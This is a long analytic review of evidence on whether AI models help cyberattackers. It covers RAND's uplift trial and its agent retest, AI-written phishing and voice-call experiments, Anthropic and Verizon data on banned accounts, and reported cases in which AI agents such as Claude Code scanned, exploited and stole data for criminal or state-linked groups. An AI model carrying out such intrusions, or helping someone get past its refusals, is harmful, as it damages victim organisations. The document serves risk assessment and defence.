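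Even an Easy challenge on FrontierCyber can require finding a new flaw in current software, which no low-sophistication intrusion requires. Some challenges use older versions with known flaws, which is closer to what ordinary criminals do, but the published totals combine both kinds. In a test closer to everyday conditions, AISI ran several leading models on a test copy of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the live version. It reports that every model found weaknesses worth fixing.

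A model that scores low on FrontierCyber may still be able to break into a badly defended company's network. Irregular recorded no verified solves for Kimi K3 on the benchmark, but this open-weight model took over AISI's simulated company network without human help.

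## Trials with low-skilled attackers and with phishing targets

An AI model that can take over a test network by itself may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it for. Premise 3 assumes that a lack of skill holds back some would-be attackers. The most direct test of whether AI helps such people is to give them all the same hacking tasks and randomly choose who gets AI. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a clear difference in their results is evidence of uplift.

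### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned a trial of this kind from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks that added up to a complete attack. Half could use AI models that were among the best at the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The other half had no AI. Some participants were novices and others were technical people, a few with a background in cybersecurity.

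Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

A trial of this size can easily miss a large effect. Suppose 78 of the participants were novices, and 8 of the 39 without AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 15 of the 39 with AI. The gap would be seven people, or 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +38 points. With those completion rates, RAND would have needed roughly 100 novices in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. A non-significant result could therefore mean that AI is useless to novices or that it helps them a great deal.

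AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think the AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Help with the early steps is less worrying than help with the later ones, since a criminal earns nothing from an unfinished attack. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not significant either, and they cover only the people who finished, a group that AI may have changed by helping some people finish.

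The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those who were refused needed three or more follow-ups.

The low completion rates are more informative than the uplift estimates. They show that skill was a barrier, since most people could not carry out the harder attacks even with hours to spend on them, and that a 2025 chatbot did not remove it.

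### The retest with an agent

By April 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. RAND had given the human participants up to eight hours. The retest cost Sperisen and colleagues less than $20. They put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

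The main change in the retest was that an agent, Claude Code, replaced the chatbot. Someone using a chatbot has to describe the situation, copy a suggested command, run it, make sense of any error message and decide what to report back. A novice can go wrong at any of these steps. Claude Code runs the command itself, reads the result and tries something else if the command fails. But the models had also improved between the two studies, so we can't tell from the retest how much of the gain came from the agent and how much from the newer models.

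The targets had not changed, and they were still passive machines with nobody defending them.

No novices took part in the retest and there was no comparison group, so it was not a second randomised trial. RAND's researchers operated the agent and inferred that anyone able to install it could do the same. That inference is reasonable for these challenges because the researchers contributed so little, but a novice might not recognise a stalled process, or might believe a model that wrongly reported success. One model also used progress that a different model had left on a target. RAND treats this as a warning about systems that defenders have only half repaired, but the leftover progress may also have made that run easier than the task the human participants faced.

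*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) provides a little evidence from a beginner. It is a case study of one person with no hacking experience who used an AI agent framework on five CTF challenges. It reports that she solved four, and that most of the human competitors who tried the fifth also failed to solve it. However, she was hardly a typical novice, because she was one of the researchers and had a background in systems engineering.

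A much larger comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition that the training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 73% of the 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. This fits RAND's tentative finding that weaker hackers gain more from AI. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been keener or better prepared.

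### AI-written phishing

Hacking challenges leave out deception, and experiments that test it usually study the victims. Researchers send people emails written by different kinds of author and count how many recipients click on a link.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the best of these trials, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They emailed 7,741 staff at a German university as part of the university's security training. Some emails were generic, and others were spear phishing, tailored to each recipient. For the AI version, software searched the web for information about each person and wrote the email without human help.

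| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by the number of emails sent.)

AI was no better than a person at writing a generic email. Its advantage came from personalising thousands of emails. Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation multiplied clicks by 2.74, while BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the lead author's institute, gives a figure of 2.4. The trial's main comparison overstates the advantage because everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public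 information online, and about 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8.

The human expert had the same information as the AI and only seven minutes per email, but did much better. Even allowing for the small sample, the expert's true click rate was probably at least 17%. However, the expert needed about half an hour of work per click, while the AI emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click.

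Better models would probably narrow the gap, since the researchers used small models they could run on their own hardware. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have reduced clicks. But it had also set its spam filter to let the emails through. That may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

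More information about a person did not always make the email more convincing. Among the people with the most public information, 6.3% clicked on a personalised email, barely more than the 5–6% who clicked on a generic one. Czybik and colleagues found that models given more material paraphrased more and strayed from the facts about the recipient.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written using four levels of detail about each person's job. With each extra level, the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28%, so they roughly doubled between the lowest level and the highest. Accurate details about a person's role or colleagues made an email more believable, but wrong or vague ones aroused suspicion. The participants knew that the emails were simulated, and what people say they would do is a weak guide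 to what they do in a busy inbox.

Researchers often accept that weakness for ethical reasons. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, measures how suspicious AI-written emails seem to people rather than sending them to their targets, which would raise substantial ethical concerns.

The most quoted figures come from a much smaller experiment. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) divides 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct. With about 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 73%. So the experiment is weak evidence that AI equals human experts, and the larger German trial found that AI did not equal them.

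The security company Kaseya has repeated these numbers as general click rates, 54% for AI-generated phishing and 12% for standard malicious messages, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*. That is misleading because the human experts in the experiment also reached 54%, so the difference can't be due to AI alone.

An older field trial did find that AI performed about as well as people at a different task, writing phishing emails. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a trial in which about 9,000 employees of a large public university were sent emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation. The AI-written emails performed much like the human-written ones, according to *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), another version of the same study.

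Click rates from different trials are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the story in the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes a 2017 trial with 7,225 undergraduates. An email threatening their course registration had a click rate of 37.3%, against an average of 13.3% across all the emails. Choosing the right story made a bigger difference in that trial than AI personalisation did in the German one.

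### AI voice calls

There is much less evidence on phone calls. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built an AI caller and tested it on 240 people playing employees of a fictitious company. The caller got 52% of them to reveal sensitive information, all of it invented. The rate was 77% among people given no warning about such calls and 33% among those given the strongest warning. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

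The four groups in this experiment differed only in how much warning they had. No group spoke to a human caller, so the results can't show how AI compares with a human con artist. The participants also had nothing to lose by giving away a made-up secret. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks by phone and text message, the median success rate was about 2%, compared with 1.4% for email. The 2% figure comes from 35 campaigns and measures a different kind of success, but it is still a reason not to apply the experiment's 52% to real companies.

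The experiment also differed from the carefully prepared impersonation at Marks & Spencer, because Figueiredo and colleagues gave their AI caller a cover story but told it nothing about the person it was calling except a name. A modern voice model with a researched story might do far better, or it might fail when an experienced help-desk worker asked an awkward question, but none of these trials tested that.

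### From a click to a breach

Clicking on a phishing link usually just opens a web page. In a typical password theft, the victim then has to type in a password, and the attacker has to get past any second login factor. Even then, the account may not lead to anything valuable. At Change Healthcare, attackers who had a support employee's login still had nine days of work to do.

Many people who click on a phishing link don't go on to enter their login details. Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026) describes a year of simulated attacks that the training company Pistachio ran on 123,692 users. In construction, where people clicked most, the cumulative click rate was 41%, but only 16% gave away their login details. Users twelve months into their training reported 1.8 suspicious emails for every one they clicked on. A single report can let the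 security team remove the same email from everyone else's inbox.

Personalised emails may also weaken that defence. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, as emails grew more personal, people who did not intend to click became less likely to report them and more likely just to delete them. A click rate alone would not measure this effect.

John Wilson of the security company Fortra considers the click rate the most important measure because a click alone can let malware infect an organisation, without anyone entering a password. Recipients reported only one in ten of the 13.9 million simulated phishing messages he discusses in Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026).

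If an attacker needs only one click, how much a better email helps depends on how many people receive it. Suppose each employee has a 6% chance of clicking on a generic email and a 10% chance of clicking on a personalised one, roughly the like-for-like rates in the German trial. At a firm with five employees, personalisation raises the chance of at least one click from 27% to 41%. At a firm with 200 employees, the chance is over 99.9% either way. AI personalisation would therefore help most against small firms, or against the few people in a large firm whose accounts are worth having. This may partly explain why phishing's share of breaches has stayed flat even though AI has made good emails easy to produce.

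### How much of a barrier skill is

The phishing trials compare emails, so they do not measure uplift in the way RAND's trial does. To measure it, researchers would have to ask novices to run phishing campaigns with and without AI. In the German trial, security researchers built the software that wrote the personalised emails, which a novice might not have been able to do.

Even so, skill was probably never much of a barrier to basic phishing. The generic human email in that trial was a password-reset template that the university had already used in training, and it did as well as the AI's. Criminals can also buy ready-made phishing kits, some of which get past two-factor authentication, and Fortra says running a campaign now takes only a few clicks. AI mainly saves a phisher the work of researching each victim. That could still lead to more attacks, but because each one would take less work,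 not because unskilled people could newly carry them out.

Hacking into a network is different, because RAND's participants ran into a skill barrier in 2025. By April 2026, agents had removed most of that barrier for the same passive targets. Premise 3 was therefore well founded for intrusions that take several technical steps. How much of the barrier remains against a defended network is unknown. A good test would give some novices a current agent and others only ordinary tools, while a security team defends the target.

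Such a trial would still not show which attackers will adopt AI first. In Hack The Box's 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Only 54 teams overall had registered an agent, and 33 of those finished in the top 100. The agents may have helped them place that high, but Hack The Box thinks the best teams had simply made AI part of how they work. If criminals do the same, the early gains will go mostly to people who could already hack, even if beginners have more to gain.

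## How attackers have used AI, from records of banned accounts

Records of accounts that AI companies have closed for hacking are rougher evidence than trials in which researchers give people AI. They are also more realistic, because the account holders chose their own targets and decided where they wanted help. The records mainly help assess premise 3, that a lack of skill holds some attackers back. They also partly test premise 1, since attackers who needed unusual methods would probably have asked about them.

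### Requests from 793 banned users

For its 2026 breach report, Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic matched each user's activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. It counted a technique whether the user had Claude write code for it or carry it out as an agent.

The median user sought help with 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Anthropic put fewer than 1% of these users in its high or critical risk categories.

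Verizon also looked at 837 recorded uses of AI for getting into a system. Phishing made up 44% of them, much more than the 16% of breaches that begin with it. Exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32%, close to its 31% share of breaches, but this may be a coincidence because the AI figures come from requests to a single company and the breach figures from successful attacks.

The sample is biased in both directions. It leaves out attackers who hid their purpose from Anthropic or ran an open-weight model on their own machines, and they may well be more careful than average. It also leaves out users with too little activity to analyse, such as someone who asked two questions and gave up. Anthropic may also have seen only part of what the included users did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers using different companies' models at different points in an operation,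 so the true median could be higher than 15.

### How common the techniques were

Verizon examined whether AI was helping attackers use techniques that few of them had used before. It measured this using MITRE's public list of known malicious programs and hacking tools, which includes the techniques each one uses.

1. Anthropic recorded each technique that a user sought help with as one observation.
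2. Verizon counted how many tools on MITRE's list use that technique. A high count means that attackers already have plenty of examples to copy.
3. Verizon gave each observation the count for its technique and found the median of all 9,897 observations.

Suppose one user asks for help with three techniques, which appear in 200, 55 and 1 known tools. That user adds three observations to the total. Only the third is rare, because Verizon defines a rare technique as one that appears in at most one known tool.

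The median was 55 tools. Fewer than 250 of the observations, under 2.5%, were rare. Common requests included disguising files and cleaning up evidence after an attack. A rare one involved tampering with the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads.

This is good evidence that attackers mostly used AI for familiar kinds of work. It is weaker evidence that the work was easy, because a technique can be common and still take skill. For example, Verizon gives process injection (running malicious code inside another program) as an example of a well-documented technique, but writing a version that gets past current security software is still hard for a beginner.

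The measure also can't distinguish a zero-day from a known flaw. ATT&CK has a single entry for exploiting an internet-facing program, whether the flaw is known or newly discovered. Verizon's figures would therefore count an attacker who used AI to discover a new flaw in a web application as using a very common technique. Premise 1 defines a simple intrusion partly by the absence of a newly discovered flaw, so the 2.5% figure does not test that part of the premise.

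Verizon acknowledges the related limit that "rare" can only mean rare within ATT&CK. If an attacker invents a method that isn't in the catalogue, an analyst has to file it under the nearest entry or leave it out.

### Preparing an attack and carrying one out

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic, extended the analysis to 832 accounts over the year ending in March 2026. It draws on the same investigations as Verizon's study, with one more month of data, so its agreement with Verizon is not independent confirmation. It gives much more detail about the stage of an attack at which people used AI.

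| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Only 54 users got help with lateral movement. Techniques for attacking Active Directory and cloud services were also less common than their importance in real attacks would suggest.

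The figure has several possible explanations besides AI being of little use inside a victim's network. Some people who write malware sell it and never break into a network themselves. Anthropic may have closed other accounts before their owners got into a network. Experienced criminals may not have needed help with work that free tools already do well.

No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, until April 2026, the month after the study ended. So the 6.5% comes from a period when models were still fairly poor at this kind of work.

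During the year, attackers' use of AI began to shift from phishing toward activity inside compromised systems. Between the first six months and the second, help with finding accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9% and help with automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while help with phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes are modest, and the median user sought help with 16 techniques in both halves.

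### Anthropic's risk score

Anthropic's risk ratings changed more. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. The meaning of this rise depends on how Anthropic calculates the rating.

Anthropic gives each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and how much damage the activity did or could do. Traditional risk formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail.

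In an invented example where each component is scored out of 10, a user might get 8 for clear criminal intent, 7 for extensive help with malware, and 0 for impact because nobody has found a victim. Adding the scores gives 15 out of 30, while multiplying them gives 0. Anthropic prefers to add because it wants to notice this user before there is a victim. The total measures how much an account should worry Anthropic. The disadvantage, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that a high score doesn't predict a successful attack.

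The rise from 33% to 56% is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of this size, but it does not mean that more attacks succeeded. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. According to Verizon, an account's rating depends partly on how often Anthropic's detection systems flag it, so a more sensitive system could raise the ratings even if users behaved as before. The models also improved during the year, which would tend to increase their contribution to whatever a user was attempting. Almost all of the increase must reflect a shift from low to medium ratings, since so few accounts reached the top two categories.

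Guru and colleagues also tested whether more skilled attackers had higher scores. Because the score included technical sophistication, they removed that component before comparing it with the rest. The correlation was weak (r = 0.28), so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques people used also varied little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives an average of about 16 for the least skilled users and 20 for the most skilled.

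Anthropic concludes that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. If so, premise 3 is well supported, because AI supplied a skill those people lacked. But a beginner who asks for help with 16 techniques may fail at all of them, and the score might not reflect that.

The way accounts entered the sample may also have weakened the correlation. Anthropic can study only the accounts it notices. A beginner probably gets noticed by asking for something plainly dangerous, while an expert may get noticed by showing unusual knowledge. The sample would then leave out beginners who asked only for fairly harmless things, so skill and risk could look almost unrelated among banned users even if they were closely related among attackers in general.

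GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the possibly state-sponsored group behind the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025, had the highest risk score in the study, the maximum of 100. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. It ran Claude Code on a standard hacking version of Linux and connected it to open-source security-testing tools. Claude then explored targets, exploited flaws, moved through networks and stole data, choosing many of the next steps itself, while people intervened at only a few key moments. The individual techniques were ordinary, but the group stood out because it built software to chain them together. ATT&CK has no entry for such software.

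### Signs of AI in actual breaches

Phishing started 16% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, the same share as the year before, even though Verizon had already found that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. If AI had made phishing much more effective, that share should have grown. Verizon suspects that AI has not raised the success rate of phishing against organisations. AI may only have helped poor writers produce decent text in their victims' language. That would be consistent with the German university trial, where generic emails written by AI did no better than those written by people.

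A flat share is only moderately strong evidence, however. If phishing starts 16 of 100 breaches and AI then doubles the number of breaches of every kind, phishing starts 32 of 200, which is still 16%. We can't tell from the raw totals whether this has happened, because Verizon has widened its data collection. Its data also exclude fraud against private individuals, where better writing might help criminals more.

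Email phishing has fallen steadily among Mandiant's cases, which is even harder to reconcile with AI giving attackers a large advantage. Voice phishing became more common, though, so some criminals may have switched from email to voice.

Mandiant saw attackers using AI more in 2025, especially in the early stages of an attack, but it still blamed most successful intrusions on human and systemic failures. It did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Its view deserves weight because its consultants see attacks that worked, whereas Anthropic mostly sees attempts.

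Investigators can also miss the use of AI. An attacker who has a chatbot research the victim and fix a script leaves no record of the conversation on the victim's machines. Mandiant's wording is also consistent with AI having made many attacks quicker or cheaper without directly causing them. Mandiant's judgement covers 2025, before most of the large gains in models' hacking skills.

### Misuse reports since early 2026

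By the spring of 2026, Mandiant had investigated a case in which an attacker used AI to steal credentials. After breaking into one organisation's cloud systems, the attacker used a coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign to steal other organisations' credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the campaign took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials. AI agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and changed internet addresses without help.

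Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes similar cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Several involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In another case, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic notes that operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the AI.

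The attackers in these cases mostly used old methods, such as stealing credentials, exploiting unpatched network equipment and phishing. Anthropic thinks AI has changed the economics of attacks, because it now does work that used to require a team. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how the typical attacker uses AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that attackers, much like other users, still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting.

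OpenAI's reports are less dramatic, partly because they cover different crimes. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers adding AI to their existing methods. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mainly about scams and covert political influence, so they contain little evidence about intrusions.

Some of the 2026 cases go beyond known flaws. Google found criminals planning a mass attack with a zero-day that it believes they discovered and exploited with AI's help. The code contained signs of a model's work, including textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The flaw let an attacker bypass the second login factor in a popular administration tool, but only with a valid password, so even this attack depended partly on stolen credentials. Google told the software's maker and may have prevented the campaign.

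Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose automated research on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Two of its members were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

The case in Anthropic's report that best supports premise 3 is that of a lone French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks in Europe. The activist tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14 of them, using Claude for a month with access keys stolen from paying customers. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and the activist used it to break into at least four sites. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious threats, but measuring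 uplift would require knowing what this activist could have done without AI, which the report doesn't establish.

The FBI made a broader claim about skill in a November 2026 alert about ARTEX, a free AI framework that various attackers had used since at least August. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). This warning is about what the tool makes possible. Data on what share of its users are beginners, and how often those beginners succeed, would be better evidence for premise 3.

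Attackers' use of AI is also quickly becoming more autonomous. In early September, Google reported that it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. By mid-November, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), it had identified exploit_agent, a framework that studies software, develops exploits and launches them without a person directing each step. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, though not necessarily with new methods.

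These frameworks make attacks faster, but for now they are also easier to detect. Google found that they leave traces in network traffic and code, which fits the leading models' weak scores on evasion in Irregular's tests. The criminals most likely to benefit are therefore those attacking organisations that don't monitor for intrusions.

People still make the most important decisions in the operations Anthropic studied, including whom to attack and how to turn stolen data into money. A human directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. Anthropic expects AI to lower the cost of each attack much more than it raises the reward, so criminals will find it worthwhile to attack victims they would previously have ignored.

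## Whether more attack skill leads to more harm: economic arguments and risk models

If AI makes attacks cheaper, it will add much harm only where cost or a shortage of skill now limits criminals. To judge this, risk analysts split the yearly harm from attacks into factors and estimate how AI changes each one.

### The arithmetic of harm

The usual formula is:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

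Analysts calculate the chance that every step of an attack succeeds by multiplying the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance that the second succeeds if the first did, and so on through the last step.

Suppose 1,000 criminals each attack 10 companies a year. Each attack has a 0.5 chance of getting in, then a 0.2 chance of spreading through the network, then a 0.5 chance of stealing or encrypting something valuable. This means 5% of the 10,000 attacks succeed. If each of those 500 successes does $100,000 of damage, the yearly harm is $50 million.

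| Change | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | $50 million |
| Chance of getting in rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 10,000 | 9% | 900 | $90 million |
| Three times as many criminals | 30,000 | 5% | 1,500 | $150 million |
| Three times as many criminals, but they can profit from only 600 successes | Fewer than 30,000 | 5% | 600 | $60 million |

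In this example, an AI tool that helps only with getting in could at most double the harm, because a step's success rate can't exceed 100%. A tool that helps with spreading could multiply the harm by up to five. The hardest step has the most room for improvement, so a model's results on cyber ranges may matter more than those on exploit benchmarks.

Increases in different factors also multiply. If AI doubled the attempts, raised the chance of success by half and raised the damage by a fifth, the harm would be 3.6 times as high. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the harm with and without AI for each type of attack and adds up the differences.

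The last row assumes that criminals stop attacking once they can't make money from more victims, for instance because they have run out of ways to launder the payments. If they find this out only after breaking in, the victims still have to repair their systems, and the harm will be well above $60 million.

People also disagree about how large a rise in cybercrime would be worrying. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (March 2026), by Lukošiūtė, Halstead and others, notes that AI companies and governments want thresholds for action, but that it is unclear whether, say, a 10% rise should trigger action.

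### Why most potential victims escape

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that attackers' economic constraints matter more than their technical abilities. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), he observes that most people ignore most security advice, yet few of them suffer regular harm. He attributes this partly to the scarcity of attackers. Even two million attackers would each have a thousand of the world's then two billion internet users to attack.

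Whether more attack skill leads to more harm also depends on profit. An attacker who wants money has to choose a victim, break in and turn the access into cash. To make a profit, the attacker's average gain across successful and failed attacks must exceed the average cost of all three steps.

Herley separates attacks by how their costs grow with the number of people attacked. Mass phishing is scalable, because sending twice as many emails costs hardly any more. But everyone sees such attacks, which attracts both defenders and rival criminals. Attacks that need work on each victim, such as well-researched spear phishing and elaborate confidence tricks, are not scalable. They can succeed far more often, but the attacker has to find victims who are worth the work. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, this is possible only if a few people are worth much more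 than the rest and the attacker can see who they are.

Profitable targets are hard to find. Suppose one company in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable companies as among the others (10,000 divided by 20). Herley cites figures for mammograms, which flag about 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of only 14.5. An attacker with a poor sign has to be very selective and will miss nearly all the profitable companies.

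The same calculation illustrates what AI could change. If an attack costs $5,000 and a success brings in $100,000, the attacker breaks even when one attack in 20 succeeds. If AI cuts the cost to $500, one in 200 is enough, and the sign needs to be only 50 times as common among profitable companies as among unprofitable ones. The attacker can then target many victims who were not worth attacking before, without getting better at choosing them or breaking in.

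Easier break-ins don't help attackers much if they can't turn them into money. Herley describes bank fraud in which stealing passwords was easy, but banks could reverse the transfers. Thieves needed "money mules", people who receive stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule was good for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limited the fraud. Herley also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

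These examples are old and mostly concern individuals. Ransomware against companies avoids the mule problem because the victim sends the money, usually in cryptocurrency. But most ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay, so an attacker still can't count on making money from a successful break-in.

### If simple attacks were already cheap

Premise 1 is in tension with premise 3, because the easier most intrusions are, the less AI can help attackers. If simple attacks work, criminals are presumably already carrying them out. Scanning tools, shared exploits and stolen logins are already free or cheap, and AI can add little to a step that nearly always works or a tool that costs nothing.

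Phishing offers some evidence for this objection. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a jump in attacks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts phishing attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop. It attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. Phishers were apparently limited more by access to free addresses than by their ability to write a good email.

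Slow adoption could also explain these figures, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. They add that some scammers may not want better emails, citing Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). Herley argues that an implausible story puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes little time on people who will never pay. That reasoning weakens if an AI system handles the conversations, because those people then take up very little of the scammer's time.

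Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three chatbots on 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask. The chatbots agreed to help with at least 90% of them but answered only 33–55% correctly. The researchers rated the risk moderate. Attackers still had to know what to ask, and the help sped up familiar techniques but did not let a complete novice carry out a whole attack.

That was a reasonable judgement about chatbots in January 2025. But they also said they would be more concerned by AI that automates what ransomware crews do after getting in, particularly if anyone could download it. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has since taken over AISI's undefended test network, so by their own standard the risk has risen.

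The objection has several other answers, though none covers every kind of attack. One is that AI lets attackers operate at a larger scale. Criminals could already scan a million machines automatically, but people had to sort through the results and work on each victim's network. The PaperCut attacker's AI agents broke into 395 organisations in about two days. AI can also make some of Herley's non-scalable attacks scalable, as the German university trial showed for spear phishing.

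Speed can raise an attacker's chance of success even if the attack is no better. Going by Verizon's patching data for 2025, an attacker who builds an exploit in one week instead of four would find nearly twice as many machines still unpatched.

Lower labour costs could also lead attackers to target new victims. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models, that AI did tasks within its ability for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour. They suggest that such a saving could make previously unprofitable attacks worthwhile.

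The objection that hacking benchmarks matter little because most real intrusions are simple is strongest for basic phishing and password guessing, where a lack of skill rarely held criminals back. It applies least to the work that follows entry, which takes more skill and which access brokers leave to their customers.

### SaferAI's nine risk models

The most detailed attempt to put numbers into the formula is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It models nine scenarios, from an amateur running an email scam to a leading state agency stealing weapons designs. It divides each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK and estimates each factor for attackers without AI, using data mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI.

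Their example of ransomware against small and medium-sized companies illustrates the method:

- **Attackers:** 10 gangs of about ten people, with a plausible range of 1 to 40 gangs
- **Attempts:** 200 per gang per year, with a range of 75 to 500
- **Chance of success:** 6.4%
- **Damage per success:** about $0.8 million

The product of these numbers is about $102 million a year. Most of them are rough. For example, Murray and colleagues got 10 gangs by assuming there are 700 partners of ransomware services and multiplying by several estimated fractions, such as the share that exploit software flaws to get in.

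No step in this attack is very hard. The step most likely to fail, running malicious code on the victim's machines, still has a 50% chance of success. The overall chance is low only because the attacker has to get through many steps. If running the code always worked, the number of successful attacks would double. If every step always worked, it would rise about 16-fold.

About four-fifths of the damage is the victim's recovery cost, which brings the criminals nothing. The expected ransom is only $165,000 per successful attack, counting the estimated 70% of victims who don't pay. Harm can therefore rise much faster than criminals' income if AI helps them break into companies that refuse to pay.

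Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI would change each factor. They used two benchmarks to measure AI's ability: Cybench, the set of CTF puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay researchers for reporting them. Nine cybersecurity experts received descriptions of benchmark tasks and estimated, for example, how likely a gang would be to get into a company if the gang had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts then discussed their estimates and revised them.

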